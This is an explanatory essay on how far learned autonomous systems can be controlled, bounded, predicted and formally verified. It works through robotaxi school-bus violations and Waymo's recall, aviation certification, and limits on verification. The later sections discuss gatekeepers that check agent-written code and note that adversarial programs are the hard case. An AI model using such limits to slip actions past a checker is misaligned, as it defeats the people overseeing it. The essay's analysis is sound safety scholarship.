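# Control, bounds and prediction in learned autonomous systems

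## What it means to control, bound or predict a learned system

A learned autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses actions without step-by-step human command and has at least one component trained from data. A robotaxi, for example, carries passengers through city traffic without a human driver, using trained networks to interpret camera images and often to pick its path. Other learned systems fly drones, sort parcels, or run as software agents that read web pages and issue commands to other programs. Developers program some of a system's behaviour by hand. The rest comes from training, which adjusts numbers in the learned components until their outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score.

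Building a system this way limits what its maker can promise. A lift's maker can state what the lift will do for every combination of buttons, floors and doors, but a robotaxi's maker cannot list the situations the car will meet, let alone the right action for each. The robotaxi's maker can still restrict the car's actions, restrict where and when it drives, and estimate how often it goes wrong. In everyday talk, people call a machine "under control" without distinguishing these promises, although they rest on different evidence and fail in different ways.

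### The loop and the policy

Every such system runs in a loop. Sensors measure the environment, and a rule called the policy maps these observations to an action. Actuators carry out the action, the environment changes, and the sensors measure again. In a car, the observations are camera images and radar returns, and the actions are steering, braking and acceleration. In a software agent, the observation may be the text of a web page and the action a command to another program.

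The environment does not change only because the system acted. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions, which the agent performs by choice, from uncontrollable ones, which the environment performs regardless. A self-driving car controls its speed and steering; it does not control other vehicles, pedestrians or the weather. In symbols, if *s* is the state of the world, *o* the observation, *a* the action and *w* everything outside the system's control, one turn of the loop is

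a = π(o),  next s = f(s, a, w),

where π is the policy and f describes how the world responds. The next observation depends on the new state, so a slightly different action now can put the car in a different situation ten seconds later.

An engineer can read the policy in a written program. If a line makes the car brake when the light is red and the car is short of the stop line, the engineer can find that line, check it and change it. A trained policy is usually a neural network, which multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds the products, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this layer after layer. The weights start at some base value, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts them against the examples. No line in the result contains the rule about red lights. If the car brakes at red, it does so because of the weights taken together, and there are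 often millions or even billions of them, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Alwyn Goodloe writes that "the data is the algorithm". To change the behaviour, an engineer must change the data or the training objective and train again, which may also alter behaviour that was fine before.

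A fixed network still returns the same output for the same input, and anyone with the weights can repeat every multiplication, unless its designers add a random draw at the end, as they commonly do with language models. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses "learned AI" for a system whose training ended before use and "learning AI" for one that goes on changing in operation. A manufacturer can examine a learned system once and then examine each new version. A learning system can change after it is examined, and the FAA treats its assurance as a research topic. The difficulties in the rest of this section arise even for fixed networks.

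### Control in the engineer's sense

To an engineer, control means steering a modelled system to a chosen state. Take a cart of 10 kilograms at rest on a level, frictionless track, with a motor that pushes it with a known force. The cart's state consists of its position and its velocity. Newton's law supplies the model: acceleration equals force divided by mass. Suppose the cart has to come to rest 4 metres further along after 4 seconds. Push it forward with force F for half the time T and backward with the same force for the other half. It then covers the distance

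d = F T² / (4 m),

where m is the mass, so the force has to be 4 × 10 × 4 / 16 = 10 newtons. Two seconds forward, two seconds back, and the cart stands at the mark. Similar arithmetic works for every other mark and every final velocity. Control theorists therefore call the cart controllable: from any state, some sequence of forces brings it to any other.

The result depends on how accurate the model is. If 6 kilograms of cargo are left on the cart, the same pushes bring it to rest at 2.5 metres. If instead a draught pushes the cart either way with an unknown force of up to 1 newton, after 4 seconds it may be anywhere between 3.2 and 4.8 metres and may still be rolling. The purpose of feedback is to shrink that interval, here with a position sensor and a correcting rule, but the designer could still promise only an interval, not an exact position.

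Bloomfield and Rushby argue that every system of this kind depends on a model of the thing it controls and its surroundings. For the cart, the model is one equation, written in advance. For a self-driving car, much of the model consists of the positions and likely movements of other road users, which the car's perception software has to work out while driving, mostly with trained networks. An error in perception therefore has the same effect as the forgotten cargo, since even a flawless calculation based on it can produce the wrong push.

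A robotaxi involves control at two levels. The policy steers the car, and the designer, long before the drive, tries to control the policy by choosing data, objectives and the code around the network. The car may follow its planned path to the centimetre even though no designer wanted that path. Most of the trouble with learned systems arises at the designer's level, where no law as simple as Newton's relates a change in the training data to a change in behaviour.

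### Strengths of command and of prediction

What can a designer fix in advance? The possible answers differ in strength.

- *Exact control*: the designer determines what the system does in every situation it can meet. For each observation the policy returns the one action the designer intended. A lift controller comes close.
- *Bounded behaviour*: the system's actions stay inside a stated set, though the designer has not fixed which of them it takes. For each observation o, the action π(o) belongs to a set A(o) that somebody can write down and check.
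- *A statistical guarantee*: over situations drawn from a stated population, the chance of a violation is at most some small number, at a stated level of confidence. In any single case the system may still do the wrong thing.
- *Mere influence*: the designer makes the wanted actions likelier, for instance with extra training examples or a written instruction to a language model, but can put no figure on the effect and no limit on the exceptions.

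Exact control includes a bound, and a bound that holds everywhere implies a violation rate of zero. The reverse does not follow, because a system can complete a million runs without a violation and still have one on the next. A stronger kind of guarantee is not always more useful. The bound "the steering angle stays within its mechanical limits" holds without exception but does not rule out any crashes. A low, well-supported crash rate on the streets where a car actually drives is far more useful to a passenger, though it is weak evidence about the crash rate on other streets.

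Predictions also vary in strength. A forecaster may give the exact action, a set of possible actions, or a frequency. If the cart's mass and the force on it are known and there is no draught, the formula gives its exact stopping point. If there is a draught of at most 1 newton, the forecast is an interval. With a record of past draughts, the forecast can be a frequency, for example that the cart stops within 10 centimetres of the mark on nine runs out of ten.

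Control and prediction are different abilities, and either can exist without the other. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse decades ahead, to within a minute or so, but they cannot delay it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without predicting what will change it. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes the thermostat as a controller with two modes, which switches the heater on when the room falls to a minimum temperature and off when it reaches a maximum. It has no advance information that a guest will leave the door open or that the sun will go in. It corrects for the cold after the room has cooled, even when the cause is one that no one anticipated.

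The thermostat does depend on one assumption about the future, which is how cold it will get outside. If the heater delivers 2,000 watts and the room loses 100 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, the heater can keep the room at 20 °C as long as the air outside stays above freezing. At −10 °C outside, it runs without pause and the room cools anyway. The designer therefore needs only a limit on how cold it will get, not a forecast of the weather. Much of the engineering of bounded behaviour similarly relies on a worst-case assumption instead of an exact forecast, and that assumption has to be right.

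Anyone who holds the weights of a fixed network can predict its action exactly for a given observation. Predicting how the car will behave over time also requires knowing each future observation down to the pixel, and those observations depend on the car's earlier actions and on the actions of everyone nearby, which the developer can't control. The developer wants a statement that covers every observation the car may meet, and running the network on one observation after another can't establish that.

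### A chess engine and a robotaxi

The programmers of a chess engine can guarantee that its moves will be legal, even though they cannot predict what it will play forty moves into a game without being able to play as well as it does. Hand-written code lists the legal moves in the current position, of which there are twenty at the start of a game, and the engine's search, with whatever trained evaluation it uses, ranks only the moves on that list. The guarantee comes entirely from the list, so a network that output moves directly to the board would not be guaranteed to play legal moves, however many games it had trained on. Programmers can also use past results to forecast how often the engine will beat a given opponent.

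Limiting a chess engine to legal moves is also a narrower bound than it sounds. It prevents cheating, but the engine can still blunder, for example by giving away its queen for nothing. That is acceptable in chess because a blunder can only lose a game.

Legal moves are harder to define in traffic than in chess. Sifakis writes that the rules of chess are static and well understood, while traffic rules are "dynamic and hard to formalize", the number of other agents changes unpredictably, and the goals of different vehicles may conflict. Drivers may not cross a solid centre line, except when something like a fallen tree blocks the lane. A police officer's signal overrides a red light. A driver merging onto a main road has to leave other traffic enough room, and how much is enough depends on speed, weather and what the other driver seems about to do. People handle such cases daily, although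 nobody has written a complete list of them.

A second problem is that a system can break even a clear rule if it misperceives its surroundings. A chess program has the exact position of every piece in memory, but a robotaxi has only an estimate of its surroundings, built from sensor data. Whether an action is permissible depends on facts that the estimate may get wrong, such as whether the shape at the kerb is a child or a bin. A robotaxi can follow the rule to stop for a school bus with flashing lights only if it detects the bus and the lights. A check on its actions can therefore be wrong if the estimate it uses is wrong. As Bloomfield and Rushby remark, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

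Sifakis also describes what it would take to plan with certainty in such an environment. If each state of the world is a point and each action is an arrow between points, the planner looks for a region that contains no bad state, that no uncontrollable action leads out of, and inside which the agent's own actions can reach the target. When the model is finite, an algorithm can compute a controller that includes every plan meeting the goals. When the environment is infinite or very complex, no one can write out the full controller, and theory does not guarantee that a plan exists. In practice, a program looks a limited number of steps ahead. Safety filters, which check each proposed action before it reaches the actuators, build on the same idea.

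By the definitions above, the robotaxi's developer has no exact control over the driving. Some bounds, such as a top speed or the edge of a map, are real and easy to check. For avoiding collisions, the developer may have a statistical record and bounds that hold if the car's perception is right. The developer may have only influence over many finer points of conduct, such as how assertively the car merges.

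### Specification, operating conditions and shift

A bound is useful only if someone can state it. A specification is a statement of required or forbidden behaviour that is precise enough to check. In the classical form, which Goodloe gives, a program is correct if, whenever it starts with a condition ψ true, it finishes with a requirement φ true. For the cart, ψ might be "at rest at the starting point, with a mass between 9.9 and 10.1 kilograms and no draught", and φ might be "within 5 centimetres of the 4-metre mark after 4 seconds". The formula gives stopping points of 4.04 and 3.96 metres for the lightest and heaviest carts, so the program meets its specification.

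Many safety specifications require that something bad never happens. Sifakis calls the corresponding goals invariant. For example, an autonomous car must avoid collisions at all times. He distinguishes these from transient goals, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, which the agent can achieve and then set aside. A car needs both kinds, because it could meet the invariant goal by never leaving the garage.

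Some tasks cannot be specified at all, and engineers often turn to machine learning for these. Goodloe contrasts an autopilot that has to stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn in airspace, with a program that identifies birds. A monitor can compare the aircraft's position with the boundary at every moment, but it cannot check that the program has correctly recognised a bluebird, because nobody has a definition of "bluebird" in terms of pixels, only many gigabytes of labelled pictures. Sifakis draws a related distinction between technical systems, where a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs determines which output is correct, and non-technical ones, which take in images or language and so need interpretation. He treats autonomous vehicles as technical for testing. That fits their steering and braking commands, which are numbers, better than their camera images, so a robotaxi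 probably belongs partly in both categories.

Even a good specification holds only within a stated operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. The thermostat's domain was any day above freezing. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that driving on freeways or in traffic jams is easier than on city streets, so a developer may claim safety only for the easier conditions and have the system disengage elsewhere. The car must then detect where its domain ends, which is itself a perception task.

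Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. It overlaps with leaving the design domain, but either can happen without the other. For example, if a new kind of electric scooter fills the streets of a city that a self-driving car's design domain covers, the conditions have shifted even though the car is still inside its domain. Freezing the system's weights does not protect against such a shift. The FAA asks developers of learned systems to consider the whole range of conditions over the product's life, and warns that a departure from that range may affect the system's performance.

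### Why aviation relies on traceable software

Long before neural networks arrived, civil aviation had concluded that controlling a system requires understanding it as well as testing it. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so rare that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone cannot demonstrate a rate that low in any reasonable time, so engineers must also understand almost completely how the critical parts work and why they cannot fail in dangerous ways.

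In practice, engineers keep records that let them justify any line of code to an inspector. They begin with requirements, which describe what the system should achieve in the world. They refine these into specifications of the system's own behaviour, and then turn the specifications into code. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they must show that the specifications match the requirements, that the code matches the specifications, and that any code that can't be traced to a requirement is harmless. They then test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests reached. Goodloe adds that avionics programmers avoid some convenient techniques, such as allocating memory while the program runs, so that its behaviour stays easy to predict.

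No single weight in a trained network can be traced to a requirement. The FAA writes that for learned systems the links between levels of requirements "are broken". The designer can state what the aircraft and the system must do but cannot derive the weights from those requirements, and the lowest level of requirements is in effect the network itself. Harmless leftovers are also harder to identify. In ordinary software, engineers can find a library function that no requirement asked for, but nobody knows how to separate the weights that serve a network's intended function from those that produce something unintended. Failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can go wrong and trace the effects, is also difficult because they may not be able to identify the anomalous behaviour beforehand.

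Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, accept in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that weights break the trace from requirement to implementation, but they caution against overstating the problem. They insist that the outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable" and that similar inputs produce consistent responses. They are right about randomness, at least for fixed networks of the kind they discuss. The claim about similar inputs needs more care, because Goodloe reports that image classifiers can change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice. Two images that look similar to an engineer may not be similar for the network, and the claim is reassuring only if "similar" is meant in the engineer's sense.

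The damage also varies with the task. When engineers already know how to build a function conventionally, they can specify the correct output and check a network against it. Goodloe gives collision avoidance between aircraft as an example. Collins Aerospace similarly used a small neural network to replace a slower conventional algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance for this network. They chose this case because its stakes are modest. The network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and the function is rated level D, the second lowest of aviation's five levels of criticality. The European regulator, EASA, at first accepts no trained components at the two highest levels.

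A general standard has taken longer. In 2021 SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explained why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI in safety-critical aircraft systems. By then SAE, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE had formed a joint committee to write a new standard. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but an undated EUROCAE listing shows it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

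## Why a trained system does not simply obey a rule

The traffic rule for American school buses is simple. When a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (a hinged stop sign on the driver's side), other drivers must stop and wait. All 50 states have such a law, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Yet from autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past buses that were signaling them to stop, and some did so after Waymo had identified a cause and changed the software.

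A trained system may fail to follow a rule for several reasons. The rule may not cover every case, or it may conflict with another rule. Many policies may fit the training data but behave differently when the system meets something new. Correcting the system's behaviour in one situation may also change its behaviour in others.

### Rules that leave gaps or conflict

The rule "Stop for a school bus that is loading children" leaves unclear when the duty begins and ends, and whether it covers a car coming out of a side street. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), needed four clauses to describe the forbidden behaviour in a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). They cover passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so, or is finishing, and passing any bus whose stop arm is out. A complete rule also needs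 exceptions, so NHTSA asked when a Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus.

Engineers can close gaps in a rule by adding clauses, but conflicts between rules are harder to resolve. A car that must wait for school buses usually also has a duty to keep out of the way of ambulances, fire engines and buses. One way to combine the two duties is to assign a penalty to each breach and have the planner choose the action with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for passing a stopped school bus at 100 and the penalty for blocking a priority vehicle at 4 per second. If the planner predicts that waiting will block a priority vehicle for 20 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 80 and the car waits. If it predicts 30 seconds, the penalty is 120 and the car passes the school bus. The two penalties make the car pass whenever the predicted blockage exceeds 25 seconds, although the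 designer never wrote that rule.

The designer can instead rank the duties so that no amount of blocking traffic outweighs waiting for the school bus. This removes the 25-second loophole, but it also keeps the car stopped when an ambulance is stuck behind it and the bus driver is waving it through, unless the designer anticipated that case and wrote another exception.

### Many policies fit the same data

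A developer's training examples may not single out the policy that the developer has in mind.

Suppose a small policy receives two numbers, the first equal to 1 if a bus's stop arm is out and the second equal to 1 if its red lights are flashing. The policy multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and stops the car if the total is at least 0.75. The training recordings contain buses with arm and lights both on, for which the total should be 1, and buses with both off, for which it should be 0. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits these recordings perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only the arm, and (0, 1), which uses only the lights. If the car then meets a bus with its arm out and its lights washed out by low sun, the inputs are 1 and 0, so the arm policy stops the car and the lights policy drives on. No number of additional recordings of the same two kinds would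 have revealed this difference.

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-back data similar to the training data. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues made the term common in 2020 with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures and varied only the random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test pictures, but their scores varied much more on pictures with altered contrast or coarse pixels. The group found similar variation in medical imaging and language processing.

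*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller, Rohan Taori, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, compared many classifiers across a range of changed conditions. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually, though not always, more accurate on the changed data too. This is less reassuring for a rule about school buses, because two policies can have the same average accuracy and still differ on the few frames that show a bus with a broken lamp.

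In the two-number example, one recording of a bus with its arm out and its lights off, labelled "stop", is enough to rule out the lights policy. But the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no feature. Twenty features give about a million and 30 give about a billion, and a camera image has far more than 30.

### A correction that spreads

When developers find that a driving policy passes a bus that is loading passengers, they usually train it on that case. This training changes weights that the policy also uses in other situations.

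Another policy has two inputs. The first is 1 if red lights are flashing, and the second is 1 if a school bus is standing at the roadside. The policy multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. This score, w·x, now measures the tendency to drive past, and the car passes if it is above 0.5. In situation A, a bus is loading children with its lights flashing, so the inputs are (1, 1). In situation B, an empty bus is parked with its lights off, so the inputs are (0, 1). The car should wait in A and pass in B. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), the score is 1 in A and 0.8 in B, so the car passes both buses.

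To lower the score in A, the usual training algorithm changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, which here equals the input that the weight multiplies. One such step adds −0.5·(1, 1) to the weights, leaving them at (−0.3, 0.3). The score in A falls from 1 to 0, so the car now waits for the children. The score in B also falls, from 0.8 to 0.3, so the car now waits behind an empty parked bus too, although it was not trained on parked buses. The change in B's score is −0.5 times the dot product of the two input vectors, (1×0 + 1×1) = 1, and is zero only when that dot product is zero.

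Better weights exist. With (−0.8, 0.8), the policy scores 0 in A and 0.8 in B, which is right both times, and training would find these weights if the developer included both situations among the examples. The developer can therefore avoid the side effect in this example, but doing so takes effort and requires knowing which situations to protect. In a neural network, small corrections spread similarly through far more weights. Developers cannot simply prevent this, because a network trained on a thousand buses relies on the same shared weights to stop for a bus that was not among them. Instead, they rerun old test cases after each change to catch any damage to those cases.

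### Atlanta and Austin, autumn 2025

Waymo issued a new release of its driving software on 20 August 2025, a day after the school year began in Austin, Texas, and had deployed it broadly by mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars, with no safety operator inside, met a school bus in Atlanta that was letting children off with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove away along its whole left side, passing the children, the arm that swings out from the front of the bus, and the stop arm.

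NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. They had happened in Austin, where the school district released bus-camera video of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Atlanta's public schools told CBS News of six cases.

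In October Waymo's engineers found what they took to be the cause, and on 30 October a company committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to reassure the Austin school district. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had come after that letter. Waymo refused their demand that it keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

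Those five violations are weaker evidence against the correction than they look. If the 19 violations in the letter are the 19 on the videos, the last happened on 14 November, three days before the installation was complete, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software. Four days after the district's letter, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused service as requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

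### The recall and its explanation

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, formally declaring a defect in software it had already replaced. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. The software contained a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had been there for some time without causing this trouble. The August release then changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

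Here, a prediction triggered a conflict between two duties. Waymo says it corrected the software so that it no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. Although an improvement in one place changed behaviour in another, Waymo's account doesn't support attributing this to shared weights. It describes a changed prediction method that fed an older feature, which can also cause problems in entirely hand-written software.

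The explanation also does not account for some violations. Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall concerns cars that stopped or were stopping and then went on. Waymo told NHTSA that 12 citations were related to the behaviour it had found. Nine days earlier, by the Austin district's count, the company had received its 20th citation from that district alone, so at least eight had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. Koopman suspects a move to end-to-end learning, in which a single trained network goes from sensor data to driving, but he presents this as speculation.

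Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It also cited its low overall rate of pedestrian injuries, which is not specific to school buses. No collision had resulted from the recalled behaviour.

### After the fix

In early December the Austin district offered Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that "another two or three violations" followed. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district listed new violations on 11, 13 and 19 December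 and on 12 January, bringing its total to 24. The district had counted about one and a half violations a week before the fix, and it counted five more in the eight weeks after 17 November, which included the Christmas holidays. This suggests that the rate fell by perhaps half, though the estimate is rough because there were so few events.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the January incident. Shortly before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a bus stopped to pick up pupils on an undivided street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car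 sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Five ordinary vehicles passed that bus, as did the Waymo car, which had behaved better than the others until a person gave it a wrong answer. The incident also doesn't fit the December explanation, because the NTSB account doesn't describe a car trying to get out of a bus's way. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. It later added a 25 March incident to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

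Waymo's cars commit few of Austin's school-bus violations, but more per vehicle than human drivers do. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations from August 2025; 19 is about 0.3% of that. Koopman prefers to count per vehicle. Waymo had some 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations amount to 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 human drivers. But robotaxis drive more than private cars. Using NHTSA's early estimate of 2,000 cars, two million miles a week is 1,000 miles per car, around four times what a private car typically covers. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. The proper denominator is the number of stopped school buses each car met, which NHTSA asked Waymo to supply.

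Koopman adds that human drivers learn from a fine, because about 98% of those cited in the first term did not receive a second citation. This figure does not show that they learn, because if about 1 driver in 100 is caught in a term, about 99 in 100 of those already caught would avoid a second citation even if they had learned nothing from the first.

### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA reopened the matter on Friday 6 November 2026 with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes a statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". The regulator is investigating whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the remedy failed.

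A majority of incidents after the November installation is also weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems, because the periods before and after differ in length. The first ran only about two months, from the broad deployment of the August release to the end of the installation, and the second ran almost a year, from then until the query. A remedy that halved the weekly rate could easily leave most of the incidents in the second period, though it would still fall well short of the guarantee that the Austin district had asked for.

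The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, 172 more than the 2,895 in the query, but the two counts are from different dates. The recall counted every driving system that had run the affected software between August and November 2025, and Waymo updated all of them. NHTSA still used 3,067 as its estimate of the fifth-generation fleet in January 2026, when it opened a separate investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The November number is most likely lower because Waymo had retired some of these cars by then, though this is an inference from the dates.

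Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In a city like Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations, several months without a citation are real evidence of improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays. They are weaker evidence where a citation depends on a police officer seeing the car.

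### Writing the rule in code

A programmer could take the rule out of the trained part and write code that holds the car still whenever a school bus with active signals is near, with no other goal allowed to override it. This is the right answer for part of the problem. In the incidents that Waymo's recall describes, the car had already stopped or was stopping for the bus when a competing goal overrode the stop, and a fixed priority in code prevents that. Detection without a sufficient response also occurs elsewhere. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, and NHTSA (2026) also records a recall over construction zones.

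But that line still depends on trained perception to identify a school bus with active signals, as with Goodloe's bluebird. If the network misses one active bus in 1,000, a car with perfect code will illegally pass about ten buses in 10,000 encounters, despite following its rule every time. The developer can make the network report an active bus on slighter evidence. It will then miss fewer, but the car will stop more often for parked buses and yellow lorries.

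Asking a person does not remove the condition either. On 12 January the car asked a worker this very question and got the wrong answer. If the car had followed an unbreakable rule that used the worker's answer as its input, it would still have passed the bus.

A programmer can choose a condition that is easier to check. Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The network must still recognise the bus, but it no longer has to read the signals. The drawback is that the car will wait behind some parked buses. The Austin district demanded a rule based on the time of day, which is even easier to check because it needs only a clock. That rule would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day.

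## What can and cannot be proved about a trained system

Test drives show how trained components, such as those that detect school buses, behave in the situations that came up. A mathematical proof could cover every situation in a stated set, including those that never came up in testing.

For a fixed network in a car or an aircraft, the main obstacles to proving properties of the network are the amount of computation required and the difficulty of writing down what to prove. Some writers on AI safety hold that such proofs are impossible in principle, citing theorems of mathematical logic that are correct but rule out much less than that.

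### A theorem about all programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a halting checker existed, a programmer could write a program G that reads the text of another program and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. G would run forever if the checker reported that the program stops, and stop if the checker reported that it runs forever. Given its own text, G would therefore do the opposite of what the checker reported about it, so no such checker can exist.

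In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the theorem roughly as follows: if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a checker can decide easily.

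The proof turns a behaviour checker into a halting checker. Suppose a checker could tell safe programs from unsafe ones, and suppose that a program which runs forever and does nothing counts as safe. Pick any unsafe program U. To find out whether some program M stops on an input w, write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on w and discard the output.
2. If that run stops, behave like U.

If M never stops, the new program never reaches step 2, so it does nothing forever and is safe. If M does stop, the new program is unsafe. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore settles whether M stops, which Turing showed no program can do in every case. (If doing nothing forever counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of U.)

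*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. Running the program for a million steps without incident does not prove that it is harmless.

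Rice's theorem applies only when a single checker must always give a correct yes or no answer for arbitrary programs, and those programs may use unlimited time and memory on inputs of any size.

### Broader claims of impossibility

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI". He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because a workout would do the passenger good. He claims that none of the four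 gives people both complete control and complete safety.

He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This shows that no agent can carry out every sentence that has the form of an order, but it leaves open whether a car can reliably obey "stop", and a designer can leave contradictory orders out of the specification. The highway example is a better argument because literal obedience can be dangerous, but it concerns which specification to choose, not whether a system can meet one.

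Yampolskiy also says that he is considering the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that engineers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and calls such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". A robotaxi lies between the two, so his argument does not settle what engineers can prove about it.

In Pérez-Acle's setting, which is closer to current practice, a software agent writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never open the safe", the number of the step at which the safe opens is such evidence, so running a program for long enough will reveal any violation. But no rulebook can supply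 valid evidence for every program that obeys the rule. For the rule "answer every customer eventually", neither rulebook can be complete, because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer, and a program that has answered a thousand customers may not answer the next.

A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but for some programs an always-correct checker has to run for about as long as the limit itself, so it saves little over running the program. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs that refer to their own checker, and found that the difficulty came from adversarial programs, not typical ones. He does not claim that deployed agents fail. His finding about typical programs is less reassuring, however, when someone who influences the agent is trying to get a program past the gatekeeper.

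*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a limit on verification based on the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million. Hasan writes a single decision of an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy the output must satisfy. He proves that, for any fixed sound proof system and large enough n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with its policy, and x has complexity above n".

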